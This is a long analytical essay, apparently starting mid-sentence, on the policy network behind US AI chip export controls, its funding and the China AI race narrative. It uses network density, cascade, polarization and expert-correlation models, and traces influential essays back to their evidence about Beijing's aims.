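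But the five built on the work of the first Trump administration, which had restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, in 2019. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to extend the restrictions to foreign goods made with American technology, and the Biden team later applied the same rule to AI chips. McGuire told The Wire China that the commission's staff had seen that the United States controlled a chokepoint in chipmaking, and that Trump's officials had shown the government had the legal tools to use it. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department bureau responsible for the controls, describes "a continuity of action between Trump One and Biden" in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He credits Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, with stopping sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. A map that begins with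 CSET leaves these people out and overstates the think tank's role in creating the policy.

### Why the density depends on who is counted

The evidence for ties among the five is fairly good. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, explains its first grant to the centre in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which names Matheny as the centre's leader and lists Buchanan on the founding team. The Wire China reports that Chhabra and Khan worked there while Matheny was in charge. Because all four worked at one small think tank, they form six tied pairs. Matheny and McGuire make a seventh, since Matheny was a member of the commission for which McGuire led research. This tie is the weakest because a commissioner need not work closely with the staff.

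Seven of the 10 pairs are therefore tied, a density of 70%. This result depends heavily on Matheny, who is tied to each of the other four. Without him, only three of the remaining six pairs are tied, and McGuire has no ties.

The 70% is a poor measure of how insular the people who wrote the policy were. Journalists picked these five people as the ones who had carried ideas from CSET and the commission into government, so it is circular to then find that they were connected.

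A fairer list would at least include the senior officials who had to approve or issue the rules. Adding Sullivan, Estevez and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo makes eight people and 28 pairs. If the three had no earlier ties to one another or to the original five, seven of the 28 pairs are connected, a density of 25%. All three have had long public careers, so a thorough search might find such ties. Each one would raise the density by about 3.6 percentage points.

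The list could reasonably be much longer, since four departments and the White House helped shape the policy. Adding 12 officials and no ties would lower the density to seven in 190 possible pairs, or under 4%. That figure would mislead in the opposite direction, by understating the ties. Career officials at Commerce or the Pentagon have former colleagues too, but nobody has looked for those ties because they don't fit a story about think tanks.

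The choice of tie matters just as much. All eight people worked for the Biden administration, so counting a shared current employer as a tie gives a density of 100%, as it would for the officials behind almost any government policy.

The map shows a tightly connected cluster inside a larger and looser group, and that cluster had unusual influence. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in", and several others put him at the centre of the work. Network density counts everyone on the list equally, so it can't distinguish a person who drafted the policy from one who only signed it.

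### Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that works on global catastrophic risks, including risks from advanced AI. It granted $55 million over five years to launch CSET in January 2019. Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to about $102 million.

The foundation's stated reasons for funding CSET were almost the opposite of the race narrative. It thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It hoped CSET would give them more cautious advice. Three years later, officials who had worked at CSET were helping to carry out a policy that Sullivan described as keeping "as large of a lead as possible". The foundation may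 have paid for the people and research that made one kind of racing policy possible, though it did not fund CSET to promote a race. Some AI safety advocates also supported chip controls for their own reasons.

Matheny later became head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government, and the foundation gave money to RAND after he arrived. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, citing his work at CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million that October, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* a further $2.5 million in May 2025. Matheny decided how to spend all three gifts. Part of the last one went to a new centre for research on China, a subject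 on which critics say the circle lacks expertise.

The third recipient was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds for about 10 weeks, then pays for them to spend a year or two in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Open Philanthropy spent $2.87 million on the first group of fellows in 2022, before Horizon was a separate organisation. Good Ventures, a foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

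The fellowships became controversial in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had one of these fellows, and a fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such placements, but many of Politico's sources called them a conflict of interest. Their main complaint was that the network steered Washington towards AI's long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind companies now, not that it spread a belief in a race with China.

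Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied to similar criticism the following month in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the programme independently from the start, that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum", and it says it doesn't screen them for their views. The Examiner found two fellows who had worked on export controls, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce bureau that Estevez used to run. By then fellows had served in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge,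 says Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows, so two examples are weak evidence about the rest.

Zwetsloot's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that donors instruct fellows, but it is less convincing on selection. A programme that gives no instructions can still bring in people who already share an outlook, because of who hears about it and who applies. A survey comparing fellows' views on China with those of other congressional staff who work on technology would be better evidence than Horizon's assurances or its critics' suspicions.

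Some of the more dramatic accounts of the money's influence can't be right, because only CSET, of these three recipients, had received large sums by the time Biden approved the chip controls in early 2022. The RAND gifts and most of Horizon's money came later, so they could have affected only later policy. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny did tell an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Commerce tightened the rules that month.

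Most of the ties between this circle and the AI companies are also recent. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic only in 2025. That August, Anthropic set up an advisory council of former senators and security officials to help the United States and its allies keep "enduring technological advantages" (Anthropic, 2025). Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) describes the company, its philanthropic allies and the security establishment as growing together. It points out that Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, is one of four current trustees of the body that will choose most of Anthropic's board. Fontaine is only one of the four, but his two positions directly link a frontier lab to a think tank that advises on defence and national security.

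Shared funding doesn't guarantee shared opinions, and Transformer is the clearest example. Its article argues that the technology industry convinced Washington of an exaggerated account of the race, and names CSET and RAND among the bodies that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It also discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.

### The Trump administration's circle

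Trump's second administration brought in different people, and mapping their ties shows how easily a rule about ties can favour one side. Transformer describes four of his appointees. David Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal, which he built with the investor Peter Thiel, and had invested in Palantir, a defence software company. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the military. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, advised Palantir's chief executive.

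No two of those jobs were at the same company, so the rule that gave the CSET circle a density of 70% gives these four a density of zero. Yet Transformer says, with some justification, that Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios share deep ties to one group of Silicon Valley investors and companies. Those ties run through investments, which a rule about employers doesn't count. If financial and advisory links to the same company count, Sacks is connected to Helberg through Palantir. A broader rule that counts any link to the group around Thiel, Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI connects all four to one another, since Thiel also co-founded Palantir.

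| People on the map | What counts as a tie | Tied pairs | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan, Khan, McGuire | Earlier work for the same institution | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| The same five without Matheny | Earlier work for the same institution | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| The five plus Sullivan, Raimondo and Estevez | Earlier work for the same institution, if the three add no ties | 7 of 28 | 25% |
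| The same eight | A post in the Biden administration | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Sacks, Krishnan, Kratsios, Helberg | Earlier work for the same institution, from the jobs Transformer lists | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| The same four | A job, investment or advisory role linked to the same company | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| The same four | Any link to the Thiel, Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI group | 6 of 6 | 100% |

The last rule is too loose to be useful. Applied to Biden's officials, it would count anyone whose work Open Philanthropy had ever funded, which would put much of Washington's AI policy research in a single network. Critics of either administration can get the figure they want by choosing which kind of tie to count.

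The change of people coincided with a change of policy. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed the directorate, which had been central to designing the export controls. In May Sacks wrote that winning the AI race required scrapping a Biden rule on worldwide chip exports, and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. This is reasonable evidence that it matters who holds these jobs, although Trump's wish for a trade deal with Beijing could by itself explain much of the shift in chip policy.

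Both circles said that the United States had to win a race with China, though they disagreed about chips and came from different institutions with different funders. The race narrative therefore can't have reached the White House only through CSET's alumni. The companies' own lobbying may well have been another route.

### What the overlap proves

The ties show that researchers proposed chip controls, moved into government and helped impose them. The think tank's reports and the officials' later support are not independent endorsements, because they came from the same people.

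They don't show that the network caused the policy. The five had instructions to work on chipmaking equipment as early as the transition, which suggests someone senior already wanted such controls and may have hired people who knew how to write them. If so, the network contributed expertise more than persuasion. But its reports may have given the senior people the idea, and the available accounts don't establish whether the reports or the senior people's interest came first.

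Very few people in 2021 understood AI, chip manufacturing and export law, so it is also hardly surprising that several of them had worked together. Founders Pledge reports that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. Doing without such experts has drawbacks too. After Trump's cuts, one former official told The Wire China, "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists."

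CSET also had more knowledge of China than the charge of insularity implies. Its founding team included William Hannas, who had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology and had taught Chinese at Georgetown, and Helen Toner, who had lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. Some people familiar with CSET's early work recall that it challenged exaggerated claims about Chinese progress because its researchers thought such claims encouraged an arms race. Others see its support for export controls as plainly hawkish. The centre's publications from those years would be better evidence than these recollections. The fact that CSET employed China experts also does not show that anyone consulted them when drafting the controls.

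Before the October 2023 update, officials argued for months about how powerful a chip Nvidia should be allowed to sell China. Commerce wanted to permit one "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. The other three departments and the White House refused. Estevez says that he and Raimondo both thought the controls were worth having, even though they would work only for a limited time. This suggests that Raimondo wasn't rejecting the whole policy when she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" in December 2024. Commerce had also favoured much of the tightening in 2023.

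The dispute on record was thus about how far to constrain China and for how long. Estevez describes a checklist that officials went through before imposing major controls. It included the question of whether they were kidding themselves, meaning whether a control would achieve its purpose of slowing China's military AI. As he describes it, the checklist did not include whether China was racing for AGI or whether a lead would last.

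This is the best evidence for insularity in the history of the controls, but it has an innocent explanation. Officials work for a president, and Biden had told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. After that, a junior official who kept asking whether to compete at all would have been reopening a decision that belonged to the president. Any argument about whether to constrain China would have taken place before Biden approved the controls in early 2022, most likely during the transition or earlier at CSET and the commission. Drafts, reviewers' comments and memos from those years would be more useful to an investigator than evidence of more ties.

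## Telling independent agreement from copied agreement

Agreement among twenty experts is strong evidence if each of them worked the question out alone, but it is little better than one expert's opinion if nineteen of them followed the first. The shared history of the people who designed the chip controls is a reason to check for copying, but it can't prove that copying happened, because former colleagues can still study a question separately.

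A group can become more confident without any new evidence from outside. Its members may copy earlier choices, talk one another into a stronger view, or spend their discussions on facts they all already knew. This can happen even without the close-knit team that Janis had in mind.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and set aside what they know themselves, so later agreement adds no evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even among perfectly rational people who have no wish to conform.

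In the simplest version of their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop or a policy, that has a 50% chance of being worth adopting. Each person has a private clue that is correct with probability *p*, say 70%. She also sees what everyone before her chose, but not their clues.

The first person follows her clue. The second person can infer her clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees with it, he chooses the same. If it disagrees, they cancel out and he flips a coin. When the first two people have chosen alike, the third copies them even if her own clue points the other way, because their two choices together outweigh it. Her choice then reveals nothing about her clue, so the fourth person is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after him. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person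 follows her own clue, as the first person did.

A wrong cascade has begun after two people if both clues were wrong (probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or if the first was wrong, the second was right and the coin toss led the second person to copy the first (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105). Together these make 0.195. The same calculation gives 0.595 for a correct cascade. In the remaining 0.21 of cases there is no cascade yet and the process repeats, so the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. If each clue is right with probability *p*, the chance is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

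Someone who relied on her own clue would be wrong 30% of the time, so a line of a thousand people is barely more reliable than one person. If three people voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong 22% of the time. With nine voters, it would be wrong about 10% of the time. The people in the cascade have far more information between them than the nine voters do, but they reveal almost none of it.

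The order of speaking matters too. If the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else copies her and the group learns only what she knew. Bikhchandani and his co-authors found that later speakers are better off if the first person is slightly less accurate than the second, because the second then uses his own information. A meeting on AI strategy that opens with its most eminent guest makes copying more likely.

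Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known laboratory test in 1997. Students in groups of six guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. There were two kinds of ball, and each kind made up two-thirds of the balls in one urn. Each student saw one ball in private, announced a guess to the rest and earned money if it was right. Cascades formed in more than 70% of the rounds in which the early draws made one possible, and some of them were wrong. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also tried rules that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. They also observed substantial cascades.

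Cascades are also fragile. A cascade rests on the clues of one or two people, however long the line, and everyone in the model knows this. A public clue slightly weaker than a single private one is therefore enough to make the next person consult her own information again. When *p* is 75%, the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 81%. It rises to 86% with an average of one extra public clue over the whole line, and to 98% with an average of ten. By contrast, conformity that depends on punishing dissenters becomes sturdier as more people join.

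This gives a rough test of whether the race narrative is a cascade. If people believed it only because others did, modest public evidence about Beijing's aims should have unsettled it. The narrative has survived plenty of such evidence since 2024, including open disagreement from specialists such as Kyle Chan, which counts against a pure cascade. But a cascade could also have survived if the evidence on balance supported the narrative, or if readers don't realise how few original judgements lie behind it. Readers who treat every endorsement as a separate finding will be much harder to dissuade than the people in the model.

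Policy researchers also publish the reasons for their conclusions. In the model, people who can see one another's clues eventually correct a mistake, because each new clue adds to what everyone knows. The cascade explanation therefore fits researchers less well than it fits busy legislators, executives and officials, who may know only that respected people think there is a race. Copying can be sensible for them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, notes that learning from others sometimes combines information efficiently and sometimes stops learning altogether. A congressional aide with one free afternoon may well do better by following a good think tank than by reading Chinese planning documents in translation, but her agreement shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

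### Group polarization

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussion than before it. James Stoner found an early version of this effect at MIT in 1961. He asked people, first alone and then as a group, to advise on dilemmas such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a risky new company. The groups accepted more risk than their members had on average.

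Psychologists at first thought this was specific to risk. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion also pushed other opinions further in the direction they already leaned. French secondary-school students who mildly approved of President de Gaulle approved of him more after discussing him, and their mild dislike of Americans also grew stronger. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, calls this tendency "a striking empirical regularity".

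The first of two main explanations is that people move because they hear persuasive arguments they hadn't thought of. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example. Suppose there are seven arguments for option A and four for option B, all equally good. Three people know the four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each knows one more argument for A that the others don't. Each person starts with five arguments for A and four for B, and so weakly prefers A. If they tell one another everything, each ends with seven for A and four for B.

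All three people in this example acted reasonably and are better informed than they were. But an outsider who met them afterwards might mistake their shared conviction for three separate findings, when all three drew on one pool of arguments. The pool may also be lopsided because of who was invited. People who have spent their careers on American military power will know more arguments for racing than against it, whatever the true balance.

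The second explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold their group's values at least as firmly as other members do, so when they find that their colleagues share their worry about China, they move a little further in the same direction. Learning where the others stand could be enough to move them, without any argument. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found both effects, and the effect of arguments was stronger. An investigator could tell the two apart in AI policy by asking people who had become more hawkish what they had learned. If many couldn't name anything, social comparison would be the more likely explanation.

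*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes the best-known political experiment. In Colorado, 63 citizens from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They met in groups of about six from the same city and spent about 15 minutes on each issue. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

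*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) returns to these exercises and reports that opinions within each side became more extreme and much more alike, even when people gave them anonymously. The anonymous answers suggest that people had changed their minds and weren't only saying what their neighbours wanted to hear. But the sample was small, and fifteen minutes of discussion among strangers is very different from years of shared professional life.

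Polarization doesn't always happen. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, runs structured deliberations in which participants get briefing materials with competing claims of fact and value. Sunstein (2000) observed in the Yale Law Journal that Fishkin's groups do not polarize systematically, and attributed this to the setting. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one case in which the share of Republican participants who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of them had believed that immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, and the discussion included evidence against both beliefs.

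Fishkin's events differ from the Colorado groups in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which feature explains the different results. They have balanced materials, a formal structure, and participants from more than one political camp. A private workshop on how to beat China in AI, attended only by people who already want to, would have none of these. To judge whether such a meeting was likely to polarize its members, an investigator would learn more from the guest list and the reading pack than from a record of how polite the discussion was.

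### Shared-information bias

A group should know more than any one of its members, and Stasser and Titus tested whether discussion brings that knowledge out. Students in groups of four chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while the other two each had four strengths and four weaknesses. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose A.

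In the other groups, each student read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of his strengths, a different two for each person, so the group as a whole still had every fact. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although the researchers had warned everyone that colleagues might have different information. Where the information students read consistently favoured candidate B, his support grew from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% after. The students also remembered more good things about the winner after the discussion, most of which they had read beforehand.

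This happens partly because a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, while a fact that one person knows has one. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that listeners are also swayed by repetition, because they hear shared arguments several times and fail to correct for it.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. They found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had them all, as *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports. Larger groups typically talked longer and spent a larger share of the discussion on what everybody knew. Money doesn't seem to help. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*,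 paid people for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

The same thing could easily happen in a discussion of Beijing's intentions. Suppose four people have all read the same three alarming speeches by Chinese officials, and each has also read a different document suggesting that Beijing cares more about factories than AGI. Each person has three pieces of evidence for alarm and one against, but the group has three for and four against. If the conversation keeps returning to the speeches, they will leave more certain that most of the evidence supports alarm.

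Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start, so in some groups they gave two students papers favouring B and two students papers favouring C. These groups were no better at finding A. They chose him 12% of the time, compared with 24% when all the papers favoured B, a difference small enough to be chance. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, and all seven began with at least two members who preferred him. Similarly, a fierce dispute between supporters of containment and supporters of worldwide chip sales needn't bring out facts that count against the race narrative itself. An organiser who wants those facts discussed would probably need to invite more than one person who doubts the narrative.

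### The effective number of experts

Statisticians can put a number on how much agreement is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the effective number of independent opinions is

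*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Here *r* is 0 if the experts' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make identical mistakes. If each expert's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* correlated estimates has error variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*, and the average of *m* independent estimates has error variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula for the effective number.

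Twenty experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones (20 / 10.5). As the number of experts grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 200 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 200 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
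| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A reader therefore learns very little from a long list of signatures when the experts' errors are substantially correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, adding another 180 experts of the same kind to the original 20 would add less than a tenth of one independent opinion. Adding one equally accurate outsider, whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would raise the total from 1.9 independent opinions to 2.9. To get that benefit, the reader would have to give the outsider about a third of the weight, roughly as much as ten insiders combined. In practice, the reader would more likely weight all 21 people equally.

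*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, reports correlations between experts in other professions, but these can't be used as *r* because they compare the experts' judgements, and the formula as applied here needs correlations between their errors. Two excellent doctors will agree about most patients because both are usually right. The paper lists correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. It also describes 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages from the same five facts, and whose forecasts correlated at 0.60. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives the example of ten similar experts who may be worth two or three independent ones, which implies an *r* of roughly 0.26 to 0.44. That seems a reasonable range to try, but it comes from an illustration, and nobody measured it in AI policy.

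The formula applies to numerical estimates, such as how many months China trails by, and only loosely to yes-or-no claims, such as whether Beijing wants AGI first. It also assumes that the experts aren't all biased in the same direction. If they all overestimate China's ambition by the same amount, averaging more estimates doesn't reduce that error.

### Estimating the correlation in AI strategy

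Nobody appears to have measured how strongly AI strategy experts' errors about China or the AI race correlate. A reader can get some idea from what the experts publish, and a funder could have it measured properly at modest cost.

Shared sources are the easiest place to start. Broomell and Budescu's model treats an expert's opinion as a weighted average of pieces of information, plus some noise, and the correlation between those pieces is central to how closely experts agree. A reader could list the original evidence behind each expert's claim that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first, tracing every citation back to a Chinese document, an interview or a dataset. Suppose two experts each rely on ten original sources and have six in common. If all the sources are equally unreliable in unrelated ways and each expert gives them equal weight, the experts' errors will correlate at 0.6. Twenty experts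 with this much overlap between each pair would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. The assumptions are crude, and footnotes leave out conversations that may have persuaded people, so this method is better for comparing groups than for estimating an exact number of independent experts.

The timing of changes in view is harder to interpret. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, everyone who followed AI received the same evidence in the same week, so it would have been natural for many people to change their minds at once even if none of them had spoken to each other. If they all misread the evidence in the same way, their errors would correlate without any copying. Copying would be a more likely explanation if many people changed their minds after a famous essay that contained no new facts about China. The best evidence comes from people who wrote down their views before the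 event, since others may misremember what they used to think.

Forecasts would be much better evidence than either. An organiser could ask 20 experts for private predictions on several dozen questions with clear answers, such as the gap in months between the best American and Chinese models on a named benchmark at a given date. The experts would then discuss the questions and predict again. Once the answers were known, the organiser would subtract the truth from each forecast, calculate the correlation of errors for each of the 190 pairs of experts, and take the average. If the forecasts aren't biased in one direction, the organiser could skip the correlations and divide a typical expert's squared error by the squared error of the group's average forecast to get the effective number of independent experts. For example, if averaging 20 forecasts only halves the squared error, the 20 experts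 are equivalent to two independent ones.

If the second-round forecasts were closer together and more accurate, people had pooled real information in the discussion, but if they were closer together and no more accurate, the group had become more confident without good reason. The organiser should run the same exercise with advocates of cooperation for comparison. The most important claims in the race narrative, such as whether a lead would last, won't be settled in time to be useful, so the exercise would have to use smaller questions that bear on them.

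The closest existing data come from a survey on a different question, when advanced AI will arrive. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums popular with people who worry about advanced AI said whose opinion they deferred to on that question. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Four other people formed a middle group, and Clarke suggested that some of the leading names held closely related views. This is fairly good evidence that many people in that community were relying on a few sources. But anyone could answer the survey, it did not ask about China, and perhaps few of the respondents had any influence in Washington. Respondents may also have overstated how often they think for themselves, because users of these forums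 admire independent thinking.

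## Tracing the influential essays back to their evidence

To find out how many people have investigated a question themselves, following footnotes takes less work than running a forecasting exercise. Five texts published between June 2024 and April 2025 did much to turn American worry about Chinese AI into talk of a race to AGI. They contain a lot of evidence about Chinese chips, electricity and espionage, but very little about whether Beijing was trying to reach AGI first.

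### How to trace a claim

An investigator first puts the texts in order of publication to see which could have influenced which. She then copies each author's claim about China word for word, including every "if" and "assume", because later writers tend to drop those words. She also notes whether the claim is about what China can do, what its leaders want, or what would happen if they succeeded. Authors often put good evidence about Chinese factories beside a claim about Chinese intentions, and readers may take the evidence as support for that claim too.

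She then traces each citation back to its original source. She counts a document once even if two authors' citations lead to it, and she doesn't count a guess, however many people have repeated it.

At least one warning about a Chinese AGI project came well before the famous essays. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Altman said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

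### Two essays that called for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could do decades of military research in a few years. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in weapons destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because a country that cheated could win outright. He therefore concludes that democracies need a lead of perhaps two years, could use part of it to work on safety,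 and should offer China a deal once it is clear that China will lose.

Aschenbrenner thinks China could compete by building faster and stealing American algorithms. As evidence, he says Chinese factories could already make chips with features as fine as those in Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's version cost only two to three times as much for the same performance. He also says China had added roughly as much electricity capacity over a decade as the United States has in total, and that American labs were so insecure that stealing from them would be trivial.

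He is much more tentative about what Beijing wants. He writes "If and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet, and says Americans should plan on the assumption that it will make an all-out effort. He also writes "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", before listing its record of repression. Nine of the chapter's 14 notes concern Chinese models, chips and the theft of know-how, and none gives evidence that China's leaders were seeking AGI. A planner may reasonably assume the worst when underestimating a rival would be disastrous, but later writers can't cite that assumption as a finding about China.

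Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. Most of it is about benefits, such as fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. In the part on peace and government, he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he wants democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would then combine the threat of military superiority with the offer of a share of AI's benefits, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing.

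This argument assumes only that an authoritarian government would do terrible things with powerful AI, so it doesn't depend on China pursuing AGI. Amodei credits the strategy to a forthcoming RAND paper, which his readers could not yet check. Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND, had long-standing ties to the chip-control circle and its main funder, so the agreement between Amodei and RAND is weak evidence that two groups reached the same view independently.

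The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was gaining support among people in national security, AI safety and technology, some of whom privately called it "crush China". He thinks it goes against American security interests because nobody yet knows how to control the AGI that the coalition would be racing to build.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made its recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024), a chapter of its annual report. The commission asked Congress to authorise the executive branch to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, so that the project would get national priority.

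The chapter's 27-page AI section argues that leadership in AI could change the global balance of power, that Beijing has made AI a priority, and that the United States leads in chips, computing power and models but could lose that lead. The section does not argue that China is pursuing AGI, and it never uses the term.

Some of what the commissioners report would fit a Chinese bid for AGI. China had raised $47.5 billion for the third phase of its national chip fund. It planned to increase the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, and was connecting data centres into a national network to pool their capacity. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models. But these facts also fit the industrial policy they describe, which includes an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through traditional industries. Other facts in the section fit a bid for AGI rather badly. Regulators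 made companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave "safe" answers, and the head of Baidu complained that China was wasting computing power on too many models.

The commissioners drew partly on a hearing in February 2024. According to the transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), five of the nine witnesses came from CSET, RAND or the Center for a New American Security, all of which belong to the network around the chip controls. One panel was titled "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum", so the organisers had assumed a race of some kind before anyone testified. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who opened the hearing, said that "parity means the West is losing" and that technological dominance should be the goal, but he did not mention AGI.

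However, the alarm did not simply come from this network's witnesses. Luong (2024), of CSET, testified about investment in Chinese AI and the institutions behind it. The commissioners cite a finding by Luong and two colleagues that most of the state's investment funds fall short of their ambitions. They also cite a RAND witness on Chinese influence operations online, and other witnesses on quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. None of the testimony they cite in the chapter supports the claim about AGI.

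The idea seems to have come from a commissioner, Michael Kuiken. In an interview with Axios, *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he described telling his colleagues that "we should assume" China's progress could surprise the United States at any time, and that they shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He also said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". Kuiken isn't on the list of commissioners printed with the February transcript, which suggests that the proposal came after the hearing rather than from it. His argument closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. He may have read the essay, but people who plan for war often assume the worst, so he could also have reached the argument on his own.

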